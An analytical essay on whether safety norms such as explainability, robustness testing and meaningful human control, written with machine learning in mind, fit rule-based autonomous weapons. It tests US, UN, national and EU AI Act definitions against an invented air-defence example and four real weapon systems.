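# Do safety norms written for machine learning fit rule-based autonomous systems?

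## Hand-coded and learned weapons, and the three requirements

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells, and on a broad reading of the definition, landmines count too. The software that selects targets can be rule-based or learned. In a rule-based (or hand-coded) system, people write the conditions and thresholds. In a learned system, the decision depends on a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that a training procedure has fitted to recorded data. Many weapons combine the two.

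Proposals for governing these weapons often include three requirements: explainability, robustness testing and meaningful human control. Much of the recent wording is written with machine learning in mind. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, is especially concerned about weapons that function in opaque ways, and gives machine learning as its example. Yet in its public questions and answers, the ICRC notes that air defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software. It therefore matters whether the three requirements mean the same thing and serve the same purpose when a weapon contains no trained model.

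### From sensor reading to firing

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how an autonomous weapon works. Sensors measure something about the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon applies force when the measurements fit a "target profile", a general description of a type of object. The weapon performs five functions: detecting, tracking, classifying, selecting and engaging targets.

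A radar that guards an airfield needs software to separate an aircraft's echo from the echoes of rain, birds and hills. A hand-written detector compares each echo with the local background and reports a detection when the difference passes a set margin. A trained detector uses a model fitted to recorded echoes instead. Tracking software then joins successive detections into a path and calculates speed and heading, usually with equations of motion that engineers specified.

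Classifying means assigning the track to a type, such as hostile missile, friendly jet or airliner. The traditional method is template matching, in which software checks whether a signature matches one in a stored library. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that target recognition software has worked this way since the 1970s. The criteria are often crude, such as shape and height for tanks, velocity or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. Training has most to offer in classifying, because trained models are good at recognising patterns that are hard to write down. Selecting then ranks the classified objects, for instance by time to impact, and engaging assigns a weapon and fires it.

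A person can be involved at any point in this chain. SIPRI counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the recognition software only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire, while 49 could engage targets without direct human involvement. The same survey found that machine learning in weapons was confined to experiments, but this is no longer true. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen AI-enabled military systems as deployed, several of them loitering munitions (armed drones that circle until they strike).

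### An invented example

Suppose an air defence battery protects the airfield, and its rule is to engage any object that is flying faster than 250 metres per second, is heading within 10 degrees of the straight line to the airfield, and sends no friendly reply signal. Friendly aircraft send this signal with a transponder, a radio that replies to a coded signal from the ground.

A friendly jet with a failed transponder is flying home through the corridor reserved for returning aircraft, at 280 metres per second and 4 degrees off the straight line. It meets all three conditions, so the battery fires. The code correctly implements the rule, but the rule treats the lack of a transponder signal as a sign of an enemy. This is a specification error, a fault in what the designers asked for. Anyone who has the rule can predict that it endangers friendly aircraft that have a dead transponder and fly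 faster than 250 metres per second within 10 degrees of the line.

Now replace the rule with a trained classifier. It takes the same radar data, plus a note of whether the aircraft is in the return corridor, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for "hostile". The battery fires above 0.9. The smallest possible version is a single artificial neuron, the building block that Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, set out: multiply each input by a weight, add the results and a constant, and pass the sum through a fixed function. Say that training has produced

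$$z = -4 + 3s - 0.1d - 7r - 0.5c, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $s$ is speed in hundreds of metres per second, $d$ is degrees off the line, $r$ is 1 if there is a friendly reply and 0 if not, and $c$ is 1 inside the corridor and 0 outside. With a working transponder the jet gets $z = -3.5$ and a score of 0.03. With a dead one it gets $z = 3.5$ and a score of 0.97, and the battery fires.

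In the recorded flights, almost every friendly aircraft had a working transponder, so the reply alone separated friend from foe and the corridor added almost no information. Training therefore gave the reply a weight of 7 and the corridor a weight of 0.5, without anyone choosing those values. The failure is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

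Both batteries destroy the same aircraft, but they differ in other cases. If the jet slows to 240 metres per second, the rule-based battery does not fire, because 240 is below the threshold of 250. The classifier still gives a score of 0.91, so the learned battery fires. With four weights, anyone can calculate that score by hand. A real network may have millions of weights in many layers, and no one can find the boundary between firing and not firing by reading them.

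The two systems are also repaired differently. An engineer can fix the rule by adding a line that spares aircraft in the corridor. The classifier's developers have to collect or simulate flights with dead transponders and retrain it, which may also change how it scores other aircraft. These differences don't show that training is worse, since a classifier trained on better data could have used the corridor to spare the jet, while the original rule had no way to take the corridor into account.

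### Autonomy, learning, and learning during use

Debates about these weapons often confuse three separate questions. Autonomy is about whether the weapon or a person selects and engages targets. Learning is about whether the weapon's behaviour came from rules someone wrote or from training. The third question is whether that behaviour still changes after the weapon enters service.

Autonomy doesn't require learning. SIPRI gives the example of a landmine, which follows a single if-then rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. No operator confirms the detonation. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says more generally that a very simple weapon can still be highly autonomous in its targeting. Conversely, a trained model that labels vehicles on a screen for an officer, who then decides whether to attack, is learned but is not an autonomous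 weapon.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes offline from online learning. In offline learning, developers train the model on a fixed dataset and then freeze its parameters for use. In online learning, the parameters keep changing as new data comes in. Most learned weapons in the field are probably frozen because, as the primer points out, a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one that was tested. Switching a weapon from manual to automatic mode is adjustment, not learning, and operators have long been able to do this with hand-coded weapons.

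Freezing a learned system makes it more predictable, but not completely so. A frozen classifier normally returns the same score for the same input, even though UNIDIR calls machine learning systems "stochastic", meaning partly random, but its score for an input it has never received is hard to predict. Hand-written software can contain deliberate randomness too, although SIPRI notes that designers of safety-critical systems rarely use it.

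Simmons-Edler and colleagues count performance that degrades after deployment among the special problems of modern AI. But a model's performance can degrade even when its weights are fixed, because the world changes, and hand-written rules can degrade for the same reason. If the enemy buys a missile that flies at 230 metres per second, the battery's rule is out of date.

### Hybrid systems

Even the invented classifier was only partly learned. A person chose the threshold of 0.9, and hand-written equations supplied the speed and heading. Hagos and Rawat describe more deliberate combinations, in which a function produces the final result from a network's output and an explicit rule. In the airfield case, a rule against firing at anything in the return corridor, whatever its score, would have saved the jet.

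Such a guard is only as reliable as its inputs. A rule about the corridor is easy to check because position comes from the radar and fairly simple geometry. But if a trained model decides what counts as an airliner, the rule "never fire at an airliner" will be misapplied whenever the model misidentifies an aircraft. Calling the whole weapon rule-based or learned would hide this difference, so it is more useful to ask where the behaviour of each function came from. SIPRI similarly recommended shifting attention from whole weapons to their functions.

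Simmons-Edler and colleagues want separate rules for weapons in which machine learning is necessary to the system's function, brings risks specific to AI, and contributes to targeting or the use of force. They argue that older weapons with simple tracking functions behave predictably. They worry that trained models are brittle, meaning that performance falls steeply outside the conditions of training. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

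The ICRC draws a less sharp line between hand-coded and learned weapons. It distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing what will result. All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because events in their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. The airfield rule is unpredictable only in the broad sense. Its process is fully known, but nobody at the battery knows when a transponder will fail.

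### The three requirements

Explainability is the degree to which a relevant person can learn why a system produced a given output. What that person needs to learn depends on their role. An operator has seconds to decide whether to stop the weapon, while an investigator has months and may want a full account of the causes. The hand-written rule's three conditions explain its output. UNIDIR describes tracing a deep network's output back through its layers as practically impossible. It also reports early work on "explainable AI", which tries to provide both an account of the model and an interface that a user can follow. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a policy paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, argues that a legal requirement for explainability would prohibit some ways of building weapons altogether.

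Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing as intended when its inputs or surroundings vary or an enemy interferes. Robustness testing tries to measure this by creating those conditions on purpose. Hand-coded systems can lack robustness just as trained models can. SIPRI reports that conventional target recognition works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rise significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes cluttered. Both kinds of system are also vulnerable to interference. Researchers have made image classifiers mislabel a picture of a lion as a library by changing it in ways the human eye can't notice. An enemy who knows the airfield rule can evade it by flying at 245 metres per second or imitating the friendly reply.

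The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A low failure rate in tests therefore doesn't show how a system will perform in every circumstance. The battery could handle 9,999 of 10,000 flights correctly and still be certain to shoot down the one with the dead transponder.

Meaningful human control requires people to understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does, and to answer for it. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, traces the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36, which named three elements: adequate information for those who plan and carry out an attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the outcome. Trabucco criticizes all three, arguing that the law of war already requires the information, that requiring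 human approval for each attack gives up the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability after the event does not change how the weapon behaves. She proposes looking for control across the weapon's whole life, from design through planning to use. Kozlovski (2025) observes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the term remains vague and contested among lawyers.

The most developed account comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

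Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts or the reasons were different, the behaviour would be different too. Their example is a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well until someone noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It labels a husky in snow as a wolf. The airfield rule has the same defect. The commander wants to shoot enemies and spare friends, but the rule responds to a radio reply, which distinguishes friends from enemies only while the radio works. The tracking condition does not depend on how the software was made, and they say explicitly that probabilistic machine learning can meet it if it is reliable enough for the purpose.

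Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody hides anything or means harm. The programmers know the machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the machine. A hand-coded weapon can fail in the same way. The person who wrote the airfield rule knows how the software treats silence, but the battery commander has never thought about it, and the rule's brevity does not help.

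Control can also come from outside the software. The same paper suggests separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. An air force does something similar when it checks every transponder before take-off.

### Four possible answers

When a safety norm written with trained models in mind meets a hand-coded weapon, there are four ways it can turn out.

A norm written for machine learning may apply to a hand-coded weapon as written. For example, a duty to give the operator a working means of stopping the weapon does not refer to training, and the airfield battery needs such a means whichever software it runs.

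A norm written for machine learning may apply to a hand-coded rule if it is adapted. A requirement that training data represent the conditions of use can't apply literally, because the rule has no training data. But the same concern applies to the people who wrote and tested the rule, who may not have considered flights with dead transponders.

A hand-coded weapon may meet a norm trivially, without becoming any safer. If the norm requires the system to give the grounds for each engagement, the battery can print its three conditions every time.

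A requirement may also miss the main risk. In the case of the returning jet, the printout would be accurate, and the trouble would lie in the choice, made years earlier, to treat a failure to respond as hostile. Trivial compliance and a missed risk can easily occur together, which makes them harder to notice because the paperwork is in order. A hybrid weapon may need different answers for different functions. The demand for representative training data applies as written to its image classifier but must be adapted for the engagement rule that uses the classifier's output.

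## Which systems the legal definitions cover

Whether a safety norm applies to a hand-coded weapon depends on how the norm defines its subject. Some definitions go by function and cover any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whatever software it runs. Others go by technique and treat a trained model differently from a list of written conditions. Several governments have also proposed definitions so narrow that they cover hardly any existing weapon.

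Four weapons show how far the results differ. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on ships. Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, it searches for objects closing on the ship, calculates from their speed and course whether they are a threat, and fires at those that are. Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In its automatic mode, software classifies the objects on radar and launches interceptors unless an operator stops it. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that finds enemy radars by their emissions and dives on them. Engineers wrote the targeting logic of these three by hand, at least in the original versions.

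The last of the four is a drone with an image classifier that its developers trained on pictures of military vehicles and froze before launch. It finds a vehicle and flies into it. The Russian V2U may be such a weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator.

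### The Pentagon's definition

The standard functional definition of an autonomous weapon system, as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department kept this definition when it reissued the directive in 2023, but deleted the word "human". The deletion makes little difference because, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes in a working paper, the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so any decision the directive reserves to the operator is still made by a human.

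All four weapons can meet this definition because it doesn't require learning. A weapon with an override, such as the Phalanx or Patriot, still qualifies, and the directive calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Both versions of the directive, however, exclude mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities from their scope.

The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact on its own, provided that an operator chooses the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) added an explanation of how broad that choice can be. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a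 particular model of tank is not.

Whether the Harpy counts as autonomous under the directive may depend on how it is used, even if its code stays the same. If its users send it to patrol a region and attack any radar of certain types, it is autonomous, because they have chosen a class of targets and the weapon selects among them. If reconnaissance has located one radar, and the users confine the search to an area where no other radar is likely to be transmitting, they could argue that the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive puts "fire and forget" munitions in that category if their users rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

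A chosen target can also change while the weapon is on its way. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It isn't clear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for the tanks one by one. This problem isn't specific to trained models, although a drone that can recognise a single tank among trees is more likely to be able to attempt such a hunt.

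### Who needs senior approval

The directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must also approve it before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons based on their intended use, and these go through the ordinary approval process.

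In 2012 the main exemption covered supervised weapons that defended manned installations, or manned platforms such as ships, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version replaced the ban on selecting humans with a requirement that the targets be "materiel", meaning military equipment. It also extended the exemption to weapons that defend an installation remotely over a network, and to weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. A separate exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which the 2012 version illustrated with some forms of electronic attack.

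The Phalanx fits the exemption almost perfectly, because it defends the ship it is mounted on against missiles that arrive within seconds. Patriot fits when it guards an air base under supervision. It could not be exempted from review as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though operators approve each shot in one of its modes, because the 2023 directive denies that exemption to weapons that are also meant to operate in an autonomous mode. The aircraft it targets presumably count as materiel although they have crews inside, so limiting the exemption to materiel targets rules out less than it might seem to. The Harpy and the drone fly out to look for targets. When they choose from a class of targets, the local defence exemption does not cover them, and American forces would need senior approval to develop and field them.

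None of these results depends on whether a system uses hand-written rules or machine learning. The Phalanx would still be exempt if the US Navy replaced its hand-written threat logic with a neural network and kept using the gun to defend ships, and a purely hand-coded Harpy would still need approval. Technique matters only indirectly, after a weapon has passed the review. The weapon needs a new approval if its "system algorithms" change so much that it falls outside the earlier one, whether the change is to rewrite rules or retrain a model. The 2023 directive adds duties for systems with "AI capabilities", but these don't affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

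There is a reasonable case for sorting weapons this way. A gun that fires only at objects rushing towards a ship has few opportunities to hit the wrong thing, and the ship could be lost if the gun had to wait for a person. But the exemption also gives the lighter procedure to the weapons with the longest service records, most of which are hand-coded, and it would cover a trained classifier added to one of them.

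A 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in intelligence and warfare ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. While the review was pending, an article in Just Security argued for clarifying the existing definitions, especially the definition of a specific target group, instead of replacing them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a revised directive. If it has not, the 2023 definitions still apply.

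### The wording agreed at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch tried to write "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group redrafted its characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system many times.

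GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft of that December, characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. Such a system can find a target, choose it and attack it with no human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft added that a weapon is not excluded just because an operator sets the parameters of its targets. This is important for hand-coded weapons because a state could otherwise argue that a person had already chosen the targets by writing "faster than 250 metres per second" into the software.

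Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch explained his team's latest changes to observers in January. More drafts followed in June and July. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a further suggestion from the chair on this one paragraph, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted the final version.

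EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the opening of paragraph 25 of the official report, which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The paragraph drops "functionally integrated" from the December draft, changes "can" to "is capable of", and moves loss of life into the main sentence. Like the December version, the sentence doesn't mention AI or learning. Nigeria praised this neutrality about technology during the debate.

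The first of these changes makes the boundary of a weapon less certain. Functional integration implied that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. According to EJIL: Talk!, the chair thought "operating together" meant the same as the old phrase, but the article questions this. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may shoot, and these roles can change between engagements. Nobody could say in advance which machines make up the autonomous weapon. A weapon whose own software consists entirely of hand-written rules might also be part of a learned system if a trained model elsewhere on the network supplied the target.

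#### Lethality and capability

Several states had wanted a narrower text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, from an organisation that monitors disarmament talks, records that Singapore took "lethal" to mean weapons designed to kill, and that Israel, South Korea and the United States also favoured restrictive readings. Norway objected that the characterization would then cover only anti-personnel weapons. Observers also argued that the law of war has no concept of lethality and protects civilians from injury and damage as well as from death, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies.

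If "lethal" meant "designed to kill people", the legal definitions would probably exclude the Phalanx gun, which was designed to destroy missiles, and might also exclude the Harpy, which targets radars.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair stated for the record how the group had understood the paragraph. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he said that whether the characterization covers a system depends on what the system can do, including how it can engage targets, and not on its design purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals to use those other criteria and had not adopted them. On this reading, the characterization covers the Phalanx, because a gun that can shoot down a missile can also kill the crew of an aircraft. A companion clause in the December draft had already made clear that a weapon remains covered when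 someone uses it only to destroy objects.

The chair's understanding is the most natural reading of "is capable of", but it isn't part of paragraph 25. A government that prefers the narrower view can still cite the words about loss of life. Türkiye, speaking just after the chair, called the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

#### A specific group of targets

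The hardest argument in the final week was about an exception in paragraph 25(a) for weapons that attack a target or "specific group of targets" that people have already determined. The exception was meant for fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on something a pilot has picked. Under another sentence in the paragraph, a weapon remains within the characterization when people set only a class of potential targets or their characteristics.

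*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software, records that several delegations in the debate of 31 August asked to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained most clearly that the first phrase could mean a broad category within which the weapon finds its own victims, while the second means that a human has determined every target. The Red Cross had suggested the second wording, and Panama and Colombia supported it. Spain and South Korea saw little need for the extra "specific", because the text already referred to specific targets.

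Ireland raised a different and better concern, that a commander's judgement in choosing a specific target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil therefore proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Moving the word "specific" would not address Ireland's concern, because the scattered tanks in Just Security's example were all specific targets when the brigade launched the drones.

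The group kept the chair's phrase, and the chair recorded an explanation of it. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if people set only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack. This explanation is very close to the American definition of a specific target group, which also uses a formation as its example.

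For the Harpy and the trained drone, the exception is hard to reconcile with the chair's principle that capability determines whether a system is covered. Both can search for any target of a given class, so by capability they are always autonomous weapons, but whether people have determined the target varies from mission to mission. If users send the Harpy against one known radar, a strict reading would keep it inside the characterization, while a lenient reading would exclude it for that mission. The chair's statement favours the strict reading but doesn't quite settle the matter.

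#### Exclusions and the review conference

The December draft also left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A state could use that clause to keep its ship guns and air defences out of any future treaty. Türkiye's statement indicates that paragraph 25(c) of the final report still leaves room for future understandings, so states could argue over older weapons again in any negotiation.

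The characterization is currently not binding. The chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had recommended that the conference endorse its work. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference ended in November 2026 without one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules.

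### Definitions that leave today's weapons out

The UN wording covers hand-coded weapons partly because other proposals failed to win consensus. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: lethality, no human control at any point in the task, no way to stop the device once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that the device learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

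This last criterion requires a weapon to learn during use, which is rare. Hand-coded weapons fail it because nothing in them learns, and the trained drone fails it because its developers froze the classifier before launch. China therefore doesn't draw the line between hand-coded and learned weapons.

China justified its definition by saying that states should not prejudge the outcome of the discussion in ways that might hold back AI, and the definition does avoid that. Critics usually object that a ban on such weapons would forbid almost nothing. The law of war already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and whose behaviour nobody could foresee. In 2022 China listed the same features as marks of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, and placed weapons that remain under human control in an "acceptable" class. This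 classification recognises that more controllable weapons can be autonomous, but it still leaves all of them outside the prohibition.

France once took a similar view. In 2016 it described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems with no human supervision, which would probably be able to teach themselves. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the framework its commanders have set. The committee argued that such a weapon would break the chain of command, because a commander can't answer for rules that the machine has rewritten. It recommended that France renounce these weapons but allow "partially autonomous" ones under conditions.

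However, a weapon can act against a commander's intentions without changing any of its rules. An airfield battery that shoots at a returning jet with a dead transponder is following its rules exactly as written. France later moved towards the position held by Germany and other European states, who would ban weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulate the rest. Regulating the rest brings existing hand-coded weapons back into the discussion.

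Russia excludes current weapons more directly. In 2017 it complained that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the debate, and it has long opposed putting existing automated systems in a special category that calls for restrictions. A Russian working paper of 2019 defined a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. This exception could exclude loitering munitions such as the Harpy. Russia's main argument against restrictions is that automation makes weapons more accurate and so reduces civilian harm. It repeated this in September 2026, when it told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

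A definition that excludes existing weapons would stop covering each new weapon as soon as an army fielded it. In 2017, a drone that picked out vehicles with a trained classifier was a future weapon. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, Russia has used such a drone since February 2025, so the definition would now exclude it.

India would exclude systems that armed forces already operate under human supervision. This is more logical than excluding systems by age alone, because it ties the exclusion to a safeguard, and the American exemption from senior review has a similar basis. India has also argued throughout the talks against stigmatising a technology that has civilian uses and against rules that would widen the gap between states that have it and states that don't. But supervision can mean very different things. An operator is supervising a Patriot launch whether they have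 ten seconds or ten minutes to veto it. If the definition excludes both systems, no rule made under it can require the operator to have enough time.

### The AI Act's line between inference and execution

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines AI systems by technique. Article 3(1) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a classifier that does not change after deployment still qualifies. The essential condition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

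Under Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This does not clearly exclude all hand-coded software, because the same recital lists both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as forms of inference. The latter draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

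Expert systems belong to the logic-based family. They hold a collection of facts and if-then rules, usually taken from human specialists, and use a general procedure called an inference engine to chain the rules together. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission confirmed that expert systems are AI systems, citing early medical diagnosis programs as an example. It excluded basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple statistical predictions from the definition.

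So people can write every rule in a system and it may still be AI, provided that it reasons with the rules and doesn't merely execute them. It is doubtful that this distinction can bear much weight. Take the airfield battery again. As a single line of code that checks all three conditions, its rule seems to be simple rule execution. Now suppose that an engineer splits the line into three rules:

1. An object that sends no friendly reply is unidentified.
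2. An unidentified object heading within 10 degrees of the line to the airfield is a threat.
3. A threat flying faster than 250 metres per second is a target.

An inference engine applies the first rule to the returning jet, feeds the result into the second rule and then the third, and the battery fires, killing the pilot. This small expert system gives the same answer as the single line for every possible input, but the law may treat one version as an AI system and the other as ordinary software.

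The definition may also exclude some systems that learn from data. The Commission's guidelines mention linear and logistic regression, two old statistical methods for fitting a formula to data, among the established techniques that can fall outside the definition even though they have some capacity to infer. The single artificial neuron that scored the jet at 0.97 is a logistic regression. On one reading of the guidelines, that trained classifier would therefore not be AI, while the hand-written chain of three rules would be. Critics of the definition have good reason to call this arbitrary, although the passage on regression is hard to interpret.

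Defining an AI system as any program that applies a rule would have brought spreadsheets and thermostats under the Act, while covering only machine learning would have let a company avoid it by encoding a biased lending policy in written rules instead of a learned model. The drafters chose "inference" as a compromise, which also kept the Act close to the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The guidelines accept that no list can settle every case and leave borderline systems to individual assessment. That may be tolerable for consumer products, but for a weapon it would mean arguing about software architecture before considering what the weapon attacks.

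In practice the Act does not cover weapons. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the better framework for lethal force. If a police force bought the drone's recognition software for its own work, the exemption would not cover that use. It is still useful to test the Act's definition on weapons, because any rule limited to "AI-enabled" or machine-learning weapons will also have to define which systems count.

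### The four weapons compared

The table gives the most likely result for each weapon. The AI Act column disregards the military exemption, which would otherwise exclude all four.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | UN paragraph 25 (2026) | Learning or self-modification in use (China; France earlier) | Exclusion of existing weapons (Russia, India) | AI Act definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun, automatic mode | Autonomous; exempt from senior review | In, if capability decides | Out | Out | Probably out |
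| Patriot, automatic mode | Autonomous; exempt when it defends an installation with personnel | In | Out | Out | Arguable |
| Harpy, searching for a class of radars | Autonomous; needs senior review | In | Out | Out for Russia; unclear for India | Probably out |
| Drone with frozen trained recogniser | Autonomous if it chooses from a class; needs senior review | In if it chooses from a class | Out | Out for Russia if already fielded; unclear for India | In |

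India's position is unclear for the Harpy and the drone because both are in use in some form, but often without a person who can intervene after launch. Whether the AI Act covers Patriot is arguable, because the system combines many hand-written judgements about a track, which a lawyer could describe either as executing rules or as reasoning from encoded knowledge. The answer might depend on design documents that outsiders cannot see.

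Only the AI Act column clearly separates the trained drone from the three older weapons. The functional definitions cover all four, and the criteria of learning or self-modification exclude all four. A state that wanted stricter rules only for trained targeting models, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, would therefore find little help in the texts diplomats have been negotiating. It would have to add a test of the technique used to build the system to a functional definition, and preferably apply that test to each of the weapon's functions separately.

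If a navy fitted the Phalanx with a trained classifier that tells missiles from aircraft, and froze the classifier before the ship sailed, the gun would remain exempt from senior review in the United States and remain within paragraph 25. It would still fail China's criterion, because it would learn nothing at sea. Of these definitions, only the AI Act's clearly distinguishes the new method of selecting targets from the old one, and the Act does not apply to the gun.

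## Which safety requirements assume a trained model

Few of the duties governments have written or proposed for autonomous weapons make sense only for a trained model. Several predate the AI they now seem to be about, and one fits hand-written software better than it fits a neural network.

### The Pentagon's duties before they mentioned AI

The US Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a few weeks after a deep neural network (a model with many layers of artificial neurons) first won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The directive's sections on policy, testing and review don't mention AI, learning or training data, yet they contain most of the requirements people now want for military AI. Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try the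 weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

All of this applies as written to the invented airfield battery, which fires at fast incoming objects that send no friendly reply. Realistic tests would include friendly aircraft with the faults that real aircraft have, and one flight with a failed transponder would have shown that the rule fires on friendly aircraft that cannot reply.

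The duty concerning changes to the weapon suits hand-written software best. It requires testers to look for new "operating states" and for changes in the "state transition matrix", a table of the ways the system can pass from one state to another. If the battery has standby, manual and automatic modes, the table has nine cells, and an engineer can check every one. Retraining a classifier inside the battery, however, could change its score for every aircraft while leaving all nine cells the same. The 2023 version keeps this table. This clause therefore fits older weapons better than those with trained models, although the usual complaint is that safety norms written for machine learning fit them badly.

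### What the AI principles added

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the Department of Defense wrote into the 2023 directive. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Much of this repeats the 2012 requirements, such as testing and a means of deactivating the system. The newer requirements are deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, under "equitable", and transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design procedures, under "traceable".

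The principles cover only "AI capabilities", but the 2023 directive extends part of the traceability principle to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon's technology and data must be open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "explainable" does not appear in the five principles. The clause requires personnel to be able to explain the machine, without requiring the machine to explain itself.

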